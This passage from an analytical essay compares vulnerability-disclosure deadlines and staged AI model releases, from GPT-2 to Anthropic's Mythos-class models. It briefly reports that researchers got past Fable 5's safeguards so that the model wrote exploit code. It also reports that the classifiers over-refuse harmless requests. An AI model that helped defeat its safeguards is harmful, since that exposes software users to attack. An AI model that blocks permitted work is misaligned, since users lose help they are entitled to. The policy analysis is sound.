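Three days later the AI developer Anthropic shortened its own deadlines for flaws that its models find in other people's software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) allows 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest, down from 90 for both. The change applies to reports sent from 1 January 2027. The company says the old norms were based on flaws being fixed at human speed and rarely being found independently by others, and that neither assumption now holds.

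The full rules are in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A maintainer (the person or team that looks after a piece of software) who is making progress on a fix can get 14 more days by asking. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days, which may be extended by another 7. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

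Anthropic therefore keeps the rollout period that Project Zero has just abandoned and uses the severity ratings that Project Zero rejects, although both cite the same advances in AI. If Silvanovich is right about patches, Anthropic's 30 days protect users only from attackers who do not examine the update. Its use of severity ratings is easier to defend, since it lets maintainers deal with the worst flaws first. But Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree about a rating, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by calling a serious flaw moderate.

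Anthropic's dates are also less firm. It "aims" to meet them and reserves the right to change them. It had also not been enforcing its old deadline consistently. In November it still held unpublished reports of serious flaws that were past the 90-day limit, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. A vendor that knew this might take the next deadline less seriously.

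OpenAI sets no deadline, writing in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) that "We do not commit to strict publication timelines". It usually publishes only when the vendor or maintainer consents. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, the vendor cannot be reached or the vendor has not acted with "appropriate diligence". A vendor cannot tell from this policy how long it has before OpenAI might publish without its consent. The arrangement resembles the one Google's researchers gave up, though OpenAI keeps the option of publishing.

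OpenAI gave its reasons in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). It expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might need closer collaboration and more time to fix properly. Anthropic also expects models to find more flaws, but concludes that a flaw will not stay private for long. Both could be right, in which case maintainers will have too little time to fix the flaws that take longest.

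### A flaw reported on 1 March 2027

Suppose a researcher reports a high-severity flaw in a popular program on 1 March 2027, and there is no sign that attackers are using it. The table gives the default publication date under each policy, first if the vendor releases a patch on 20 March, and then if it has released no patch by the summer.

| Policy | Patch on 20 March | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Some details from 20 March, full technical details about 19 April | 31 March, or 14 April with an extension |
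| CERT/CC | 15 April | 15 April |
| Project Zero, Full 60 | 30 April | 30 April |
| Project Zero's old 90+30 rule | 19 April | 30 May |
| OpenAI | No set date | No set date |

If the flaw were less severe, Anthropic would publish without a patch on 15 April, or 29 April with an extension. If attackers were already using it, Anthropic would aim for 8 March, or 15 March with an extension. Project Zero would handle such a flaw under Google's separate policy, which has also set an initial deadline of seven days.

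Now suppose the vendor needs 70 days and finishes the patch on 10 May. Under the old rule, Project Zero would have waited until 9 June to publish the details. Under Full 60, it publishes them ten days before the patch exists. If the researcher reported the same flaw a year later, under Full 30, the details would be public for 40 days before the patch existed.

### Exposed users and overloaded maintainers

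Project Zero has long argued that those unprotected days matter less than they seem. In its FAQ, the team says that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws barely changes what attackers can do. Its reports usually describe only one of several flaws that an attacker must combine, and completing the attack takes a lot of skilled work. People who can do that work can usually find or obtain other flaws. A patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline, and anyone who uses a published flaw runs a growing risk of detection.

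Publishing on a fixed date made sense when exploits were hard to build and missed deadlines were rare. By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch. But Silvanovich now says that AI has made exploitation much faster, and a 30-day limit combined with several new findings a week could lead to many more missed deadlines. The policy carried some risk even before this change, as the team acknowledged that some attackers wait for published flaws that take little extra work to exploit, such as errors in a program's logic.

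The newer reply is that attackers will probably find the flaw during the embargo anyway. If so, each week without a fix is more dangerous and secrecy is worth less. But publication reveals the flaw to every attacker, when perhaps one of them would have found it. Silvanovich accepts that delay still helps somewhat in the short term, so she spreads the change over more than a year instead of moving to 30 days immediately.

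Some of the vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that engineers would rush to fix flaws with a deadline while more serious ones without a deadline waited. Project Zero already knew that some companies do this, and it hopes the problem will shrink as more researchers set deadlines. Vendors also warned that a company with no chance of meeting a deadline may stop trying. The gradual schedule is partly a response to that concern, though it helps only if companies use the time to improve.

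Volunteers who maintain open-source software have the strongest complaint. In It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the maintainers of the video software FFmpeg objected to a report from Google's AI tool about code that plays the opening frames of a 1995 video game. They asked whether trillion-dollar companies should look for flaws in volunteers' code without supplying fixes. Project Zero says it often suggests a code change and helps check the fix. Anthropic promises a candidate patch where possible and tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large batch of reports.

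Embargoes themselves cause much of the extra work. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) explains that maintainers working in secret cannot use their public testing systems or ask the wider community to review a fix. They must also remember who knows what about each flaw. He praises the file-transfer tool curl for moving reports of low and medium severity into its public tracker, where volunteers can treat them like any other bug. A shorter embargo would also reduce this secret work, but maintainers would have less time to complete it.

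Deadlines are hard to enforce on volunteers, who can quit. Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained the widely used library libxml2, decided to ignore embargoes and deadlines, publish security reports as soon as they arrived, and fix the bugs when somebody had time. LWN, a news site about Linux, reports that he also stepped down from a related project, libxslt, and thought it unlikely that anyone would maintain it again.

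### When the fix is slow or impossible

Computer security researchers usually make an exception when a fix depends on many organizations. Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in the design of computer processors that let a program read data it should not have access to. The chips were already in computers around the world, so chip makers, operating-system developers and others each had to make changes that made the flaws harder to exploit. Project Zero waited 216 days to publish, instead of its usual 90. By July 2025 it had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, including four flaws in phone modems that it published after 136 to 174 days.

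The 2026 policies allow exceptions for similar cases. Silvanovich says that Project Zero will still grant rare exceptions, and mentions Spectre and Meltdown. But she also wants hardware makers to plan for the sudden disclosure of a serious flaw, since attackers may find it first. Anthropic will agree a separate timetable with the vendor when a flaw affects critical infrastructure or requires a change to an internet standard. CERT/CC allows more time for changes to standards or to core parts of an operating system. These exceptions bring back the negotiation that a fixed deadline was supposed to avoid, but only in a small number of cases.

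As of July 2025, when a vendor says that it cannot or will not fix a flaw, Project Zero opens the report to the public, labels it "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's answer. This discourages vendors from dismissing reports carelessly, and it does no harm if the vendor is right that the flaw is trivial. It would be a bad way to handle a serious flaw that could not be fixed, because the threat of publication could not produce a fix.

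A court may also impose a delay. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, showed how to defeat a chip that stops thieves from starting a car without its key. Cars with the chip included Audis, Porsches, Bentleys and Fiats (Claims Journal, 2015). The researchers had planned to publish in August 2013, but on 25 June the High Court in London temporarily barred them from publishing the technical contents, and they withdrew the paper. They instead released a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the finished text, which would let them prove later what they had written. USENIX, the association that had accepted the paper, published it in 2015.

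The security company Bitdefender reports that the researchers told the chip's manufacturer about the flaw in 2012, at least seven months before the planned publication, but told Volkswagen only in May 2013. A carmaker that learns of a flaw about three months before publication can do little for cars it has already sold. A complete repair would probably have required new parts in both the key and the car. A fixed deadline is hard to apply fairly when a supplier learns of a flaw months before its customers do.

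It is also unclear how much the two-year delay protected drivers. The researchers found the chip's secret algorithm in a program that had been on the internet since 2009, so a capable thief could have started from the same program. *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015) also suggests protections that knowledgeable users can apply against some of the attacks, and the injunction kept these from drivers along with the method.

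A 90-day embargo would have achieved even less for master-keyed locks, which each owner has to replace separately. Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Labs, angered locksmiths in 2003. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), he warned that the attack took little skill, left no evidence and needed only a metal file and a few blank keys.

Blaze published because a century of secrecy had not helped. He writes in *Master Key Copying Revealed* that locksmiths, criminals and curious students had kept rediscovering the method and passing it on as folklore. Manufacturers had produced locks that resisted it, but these sold badly because buyers did not know why they needed them. Schneier mentions a thief who in 1994 made his own master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes and stole jewels worth 1.5 million Australian dollars. This shows that at least one criminal could do it, but not that most could. After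 Blaze published, a landlord could ask for better locks, but a dishonest tenant could learn the method long before the landlord had replaced the old ones.

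## Releasing a model in steps and watching for misuse

OpenAI finished GPT-2, a model that writes text, at the start of 2019. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk, but didn't know whether this would happen. Unlike Project Zero, which can press a vendor to repair its product, OpenAI had nobody to pressure, because no software update could make readers harder to fool. It also had no obvious countermeasure to wait for.

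### The case for going step by step

A developer can test what a model can do, but not what strangers will do with it. Spammers might ignore a text generator because they already write spam well enough, or some group might find a use that the developer hadn't thought of. Releasing a weaker version first is a fairly low-risk way to find out, since the developer can still hold back the stronger one after seeing how people use it.

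OpenAI made this argument in May 2019, in an update to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It wanted to give people time to assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and evaluate the effects after each stage. Before each step it would consider, among other things:

- how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size of model, and how much human help that took
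- how soon others were likely to build and publish the same thing
- evidence that people were misusing the released versions, and experts' guesses about uses that nobody could see
- how much people wanted the model for good purposes

Waiting also gives people time to act on harms that can't be patched. Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) reports that OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

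Staged release also doesn't require anyone to define in advance what would make release safe, or to produce a fix by a set date, which makes it attractive when the danger is new and poorly understood. But the developer must be able to detect misuse and willing to stop the release.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in a text. The training text came from eight million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and others had voted up. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It also made mistakes about the physical world, such as describing fires burning under water.

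On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and said it would not release the full model. It published a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but kept back the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but did not promise any further releases. It took the second step in May, when it also introduced the phrase "staged release".

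| Date | Largest public version | What else OpenAI released or shared |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million parameters | The paper and code for generating text |
| May 2019 | 355 million | A large set of sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection; private access to the two larger models for selected partners |
| August 2019 | 774 million | A technical report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models privately |
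| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so both sets of figures appear in accounts of the release. The last date comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019).

### What the studies found

OpenAI did some of the research itself and gave four universities and institutes access to the full model before releasing it to the public. This access partly answers the objection to staged release that people can learn little about a large model by studying a small one.

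Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, working with OpenAI, tested whether people found GPT-2's news articles credible. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of people in one group did, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. The 72 per cent reflects human selection as well as the model's writing, because a person generated the samples and sometimes chose among them to imitate how a disinformation team would work.

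The Cornell team also asked people to score the credibility of each model's text out of ten. In its November announcement, OpenAI reported averages of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model.

In August, OpenAI put the accuracy of existing methods for detecting the model's text in the low to mid-90s per cent, and lower if someone had fine-tuned the model. It said a working system would probably need between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent. By November, its own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which OpenAI did not think was good enough to use alone.

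A detector of machine-written text needs to be very accurate because most writing online comes from people. Suppose a website receives a million posts, GPT-2 wrote 1,000 of them, and a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of GPT-2's posts and 95 per cent of people's. It would catch 950 of GPT-2's posts but also wrongly flag 49,950 written by people. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would catch 999 and wrongly flag 999. The problem was also likely to get worse, since OpenAI found the larger models' writing harder to detect.

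Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each. Detection software performed poorly on the output, although the software could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The test showed that an extremist group could adapt the model this way, but not whether any group would.

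OpenAI saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords). It found no code or instructions for doing so, and no cases of anyone actually doing it. It admitted that it could not know of every threat.

Two further partners studied bias in the model and whether statistics could identify its writing after fine-tuning.

### Copies and larger models

OpenAI knew from the start that others could rebuild GPT-2. In February it claimed only that withholding the model would limit who rebuilt it first and give the field time to discuss it.

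By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, none of which had published a full-size version. Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, the fake-news generator, had also adopted staged releases, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs had released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. This was a success for OpenAI, since it had no power over any of them.

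Later in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. They adapted Grover's public code and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The chip maker NVIDIA also trained a model of the same type that month, with 8.3 billion parameters. Salesforce released one with 1.6 billion in September, and Google released one with 11 billion in October. So when OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, anyone who wanted a model of that size could already download one.

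### The critics and the test case

Chip Huyen, then an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release of GPT-2 had not been much use because the work was "very easily replicable". The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes her and recalls that other researchers dismissed the affair as a publicity stunt. Withholding the model did attract a great deal of attention, but a company can benefit from publicity and still be worried, and OpenAI's motives are not evidence of whether the model was dangerous.

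Some people also pointed out that society had survived Photoshop. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media was easier to make than ever, and that people relied on social media for the truth more than ever. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) argued for releasing the model, mainly because that side had received little careful attention.

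OpenAI largely conceded the point about copying. In November it acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, and said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a "test case" of a complete staged release that developers of more powerful models could learn from. Huyen also thought the precedent might help later projects.

I think of a fire drill here, which is worth holding in a building that isn't on fire.

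 But a drill should also test the alarm, and OpenAI had never said what would set it off.

### What would have stopped the release

In August OpenAI said that a finding from a partner, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to publish the full model. It did not say how serious either would have to be.

OpenAI went ahead with the release despite the unwelcome finding from its partner Middlebury. In August, the results of the credibility surveys made OpenAI "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. In November, the results made it more inclined to release, because the full model scored only slightly higher than the previous one.

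Suppose OpenAI had announced in May that it would stop if credibility rose by more than half a point from one model size to the next. The step from 355 to 774 million parameters, a rise of 0.65, would have exceeded the limit, but the last step, a rise of 0.19, would not. Half a point may not be the right limit, but people could have debated it beforehand. OpenAI instead decided that the last increase was small after seeing it. Looking only at the latest increase is also risky, because a developer could get from a harmless model to a dangerous one in small steps and never find a reason to stop.

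It is hard to name any observation that should have stopped OpenAI from releasing the full model in November. Proof of misuse would have been the clearest reason to halt, but OpenAI could easily have missed it because the generated text was hard to detect and the 774-million-parameter model had been public for less than three months. By then, withholding the full model would have denied spammers very little.

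A bad result at the earlier steps could still have led to a useful delay, because nobody had published a full-size copy by May. Even then, OpenAI partly justified releasing the 355-million-parameter model by saying that many others could already train something similar, so its decisions depended on what rivals could do as well as on what it observed.

### From withholding to safeguards

Few developers copied the method. According to The Decoder, the industry settled on securing a model before releasing it. Companies hired people to attack their models before launch, trained the models to refuse harmful requests and published safety reports. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through a service it controlled.

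In 2022 Stability AI tried to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages. It first offered the model as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, describes the leak in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). She writes that there is no standard length for a staged release. By her account, substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so 12 days would not have been enough.

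### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find software flaws and write working exploits for them better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

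Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The developer Simon Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution was justified this time.

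Anthropic gave access to the model to a group it called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were mostly large technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Apple and CrowdStrike, but also included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants could use the model for defensive work, such as looking for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source programs. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

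Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted everyone to be able to use models of that class eventually. It said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it intended to test them on a less capable Opus model.

Glasswing therefore combined staged release with a condition-based delay. Anthropic released the model in steps, by group of users, but the largest step depended on a countermeasure. A few months without misuse would not have met that condition.

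### Nine weeks to general release

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also said that Anthropic had not yet developed the safeguards that a general release would need, and nor, as far as it knew, had anyone else.

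A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that anyone could use. It said the safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". The launch came nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement.

The two statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic may have lowered its standard for precision. In early June it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but the ones it launched were deliberately crude. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request, and the older Opus 4.8 answers those that seem to involve hacking or almost anything in biology or chemistry. Anthropic admitted that this would catch harmless requests, and said it happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

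Anthropic also published some evidence that the safeguards were strong. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought such techniques were probably impossible to rule out, and aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could catch people using them. To help catch them, it required all traffic on these models to be stored for 30 days.

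On the same day Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with the safeguards against hacking removed.

### A release that was halted

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly enough, so it shut both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

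Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. The order did not explain the concern in detail, according to an Anthropic statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. When the company tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also refuses more harmless programming requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

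Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem small, and the government published less of its reasoning, so it is difficult to judge who was right. But both sides lacked something that OpenAI had also lacked in 2019. Anthropic pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that scores a jailbreak on four questions:

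- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skilled work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first question, if Anthropic's tests are right. A scale like this could become a stopping rule if the parties agreed beforehand which score should halt a release. The June proposal mostly concerned how quickly developers should respond.

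### Who can use the unrestricted model

Anthropic has since widened access to its Mythos models. From 21 August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but cannot give the model instructions directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model towards harm.

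On 6 October, Anthropic let people outside Glasswing apply for one of three tiers of direct access to newer Mythos models, starting with Mythos 5.1. The terms are in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit for organisations |
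| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

An independent researcher can apply for the first tier with a passport or other photo identification, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. A company applying for the second tier must show, for example, that its testers have recognised qualifications. Anthropic reviews applications for the third tier with the US government. Anthropic generally keeps data from enrolled users to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

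A model of the Mythos class has been generally available since June, except during the 19-day suspension, but with its hacking abilities blocked. Anthropic still limits those abilities to people it has approved, and it has not released the weights to anyone.

### OpenAI's cyber models

OpenAI had started a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, it said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse programs without their source code.

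OpenAI kept the ordinary GPT-5.4 on general release because it thought its existing safeguards were sufficient, and restricted only the more permissive version. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) objects to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It favors objective tests, such as identity checks, that the company can increasingly automate. OpenAI also still argues, as it did in 2019, that developers learn most by releasing systems carefully and improving them, an approach it calls "iterative deployment".

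The objection has some force against Glasswing as it stood in April, when Anthropic chose about 50 organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that others spent the next two months lobbying for access. But OpenAI also decides who gets its most permissive model, and it started with a limited group of vetted companies and researchers. Judging by Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview, the model OpenAI had released was also probably less dangerous. OpenAI later used the same scheme for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. By October the two companies' arrangements looked similar. Each offered a safeguarded model to everyone and a less restricted one to people who could prove what work they did.

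### Smaller models or fewer users

OpenAI first released a small, weak version of GPT-2 to everyone, then larger and stronger ones. Anthropic staged its release of Mythos mostly by user, giving a few people the strong model from the start.

Staging releases by model size works only if weaker models give some warning of what stronger ones will do. GPT-2's smaller versions did, because credibility scores rose gradually with size. Exploit writing improved much more abruptly. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, so someone watching the public use it would have had little reason to expect 181 successes from the next model. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly, the earlier releases can be falsely reassuring.

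Staging by user avoids this problem because the first users have the full model. They can find out what it does to real software, and in this case they could start repairing the flaws it found. But a bank's security team is very unlikely to misuse it. If a developer sees no misuse among vetted users for six months, it still learns very little about what criminals would do, which is what OpenAI was trying to learn by releasing small models to everybody.

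The two methods also differ in whether the developer can withdraw a model after a mistake. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2's weights once it had published them, whatever it discovered later. Anthropic turned Fable 5 off within hours of receiving an order, though defenders lost access along with everyone else. It could do this only because the weights were private. If somebody leaked them, as happened with Stable Diffusion, the tiers would no longer protect anyone.

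Choosing who gets a model also gives the developer a kind of power that choosing which size to release does not. In June Anthropic declined to name the organisations it was adding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check whether it had picked the ones that most needed the model. The Stanford researchers had warned in 2021 that people who depend on a developer for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results, and had proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing. Under the October terms, Anthropic reviews the most sensitive applications with the US government and decides the others itself.

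## Two views that reject delay: publish at once, or never release the dangerous part

Some researchers think that waiting for a countermeasure, a set date or a reassuring observation does not make publication safer. Some of them would publish immediately, because they expect capable attackers to develop the same thing anyway and think a delay only handicaps defenders. Others would never release the dangerous part of a result whose harm nobody can repair, because they think it will be just as dangerous in two years as it is today.

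### The case for publishing at once

Attackers with money and skill can do the research themselves, but defenders often need it published because it is hard to prepare for an attack they cannot study. If both claims are true, delaying publication does little to slow these attackers and holds defenders back.

Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington argued this in 2019 about Grover, their model for generating fake news. Their paper, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, describes how Grover can write an article to fit a given headline and invent the author's name. Paid raters scored how trustworthy articles seemed, on a scale up to three. Propaganda written by people averaged 2.19, and Grover's rewritten versions averaged 2.42.

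Grover was also the best detector of its own articles. The team trained several detectors on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 real ones, then tested them on new articles. The largest version of Grover classified 92 per cent correctly, compared with 73 per cent for the best existing detectors. The team concluded that if developers kept such generators private, people would have little recourse against attacks.

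In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Zellers gave three reasons for releasing the model. First, it was not yet good enough to do much damage, and a propagandist would still need a lot of human labour to keep it on message. Second, anyone could build a copy for about $35,000. Third, researchers needed the weights to study attacks and build detectors. He considered giving researchers access through a restricted service instead, but thought this would either fail to stop misuse or hinder research.

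The detection results support Zellers's argument less than the headline figures suggest. The largest Grover had more than four times as many parameters as any rival detector, and a Grover about the size of the biggest rivals scored only 79.5 per cent against the largest generator. Zellers expected serious adversaries to train a model bigger than Grover, so a published detector would help least against the attackers who are, by his own argument, the most dangerous.

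Another of the team's experiments supports a compromise. A detector trained on very few articles from the largest Grover did no better than chance. Adding articles from the next-largest version raised its accuracy to about 78 per cent. A developer might therefore give defenders part of the benefit by publishing a weaker model, or just a large sample of the strong model's writing.

Attackers can use a public detector too. Shevlane and Dafoe report that when the Grover team discarded the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. They see this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. According to the Grover paper, this filtering did not work well on very long texts.

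The team was more cautious in practice than in its argument. At first it vetted everyone who asked for the largest model, which it gave to more than 30 research teams. Zellers called this far from ideal, partly because his team had made up the rules by itself. He wanted the field to agree on norms, perhaps with reviewers voting on whether to release a model's weights.

### CTRL and the argument from reproducibility

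Salesforce released its text generator CTRL in full, all at once, in September 2019. Richard Socher, the company's chief scientist, had criticised OpenAI for holding back GPT-2. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he first objected that such models were not dangerous. When he defended CTRL, he accepted that they were, and said the danger was a reason for more openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares the release to research in computer security, where people need access to a tool to guard against it.

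Socher was entitled to change his mind. But if harmlessness and danger are both reasons to release a model, no discovery about the model could count against releasing it.

The technical paper, *CTRL* (2019), starts instead from the argument that openness and replicability are central to science, which has nothing to do with attackers. If a company describes a model without releasing it, other scientists have to trust its measurements. They cannot check the work for errors or find out whether the model fails in ways the company did not test. But this argument applies to every result, and the paper treats it as a starting point that other considerations could outweigh.

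Before releasing CTRL, the team tried to imagine how people might misuse the model and asked experts at the Partnership on AI, an outside body, to review its plans. It published a code of conduct, which it admitted had no legal force. It also gave an email address where users could report what they were doing with CTRL, though someone with bad intentions would be unlikely to write in. So even this release came after a review, and the team rejected only further delay.

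### The argument from concentrated power

People who defend open release today worry more about who will control AI. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, argue that Anthropic and OpenAI are rapidly concentrating power between them, and that open-weight models are the only counterweight for start-ups, other businesses and universities. They complain that Anthropic made its most advanced model less capable when people used it to improve a competitor's model. A company that owns the only copy of a model can limit what any customer does with it in this way.

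Lambert and Xu also think openness makes AI safer, since more engineers can find and fix problems. They quote the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". This is a good argument about bugs, but a model that competently helps someone plan an attack is working as built, and having more people look at it will not change that. Lambert and Xu concede that open models at the frontier of capability may need watching, and those are the models people mostly disagree about.

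Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July, also defended open weights after reports that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies that signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon, with OpenAI joining late. The letter warns that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". AI News' *Meta Microsoft Nvidia IBM others back open weight AI* reports that the signatories also concede the main objection, that nobody can recall released weights or easily trace altered copies. They answer that defenders need their own AI when attackers have it.

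Many of the signatories make money from open models or from the chips that run them. They may still be right about power, but their financial interest is a reason to ask how they would defend open weights to someone who gains nothing from them.

### People who cannot defend themselves

The defenders Zellers and colleagues have in mind are mostly platforms and researchers. They suggest that websites scan news articles as YouTube scans uploaded videos, and that people check the results because a detector might flag real news. This could work when a well-funded company stands between the attacker and the victim and is willing to pay for the scanning.

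Suppose instead that a man uses a published image generator to make a fake sexual picture of a colleague and sends it to everyone in the office. She could download the same model, but that wouldn't help her. A detector might convince her employer that the picture is fake, but only after everyone has seen it. Shevlane and Dafoe make the related point that leaving users to decide for themselves stops sounding empowering if no good solution exists.

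Supporters of immediate openness can reply that somebody else would have published a similar generator anyway. If so, one developer's restraint would not have protected her for long. But this argument is separate from the claim that openness helps defenders, and it depends on how quickly others would have released a model. It also isn't enough that a skilled attacker could have built one, because the man in the office probably couldn't train an image generator himself and only needs to download one.

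The argument for immediate publication is strongest when the people at risk, or others acting for them, can use the published result to protect against the harm, and it is weak when no one can.

### The case for keeping control

A researcher can wait for an expected vaccine or give a software vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, but when nobody can make a fix, neither approach provides a date when release becomes safe. The US government's July 2026 funding ban addresses this problem earlier by discouraging the dangerous experiments. Once a result exists, the remaining option is to keep the dangerous part under control.

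In 2022, for example, Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug-discovery model could propose toxic molecules, but withheld the specifics, so readers learned that the risk was real without learning which molecules to make. Waiting a few years to publish the specifics would have achieved little, because nobody can make the human body immune to poison.

Removing the dangerous part of an AI model is much harder than leaving a list of molecules out of a paper. Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that there is no "sweet spot" of technical know-how that lets people do only good things with a technology. They either know too little to use it or know enough to use it however they like. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes gave offensive answers. Its developers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text unless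 they found a substitute for that code online, and then they got everything, including the offensive answers.

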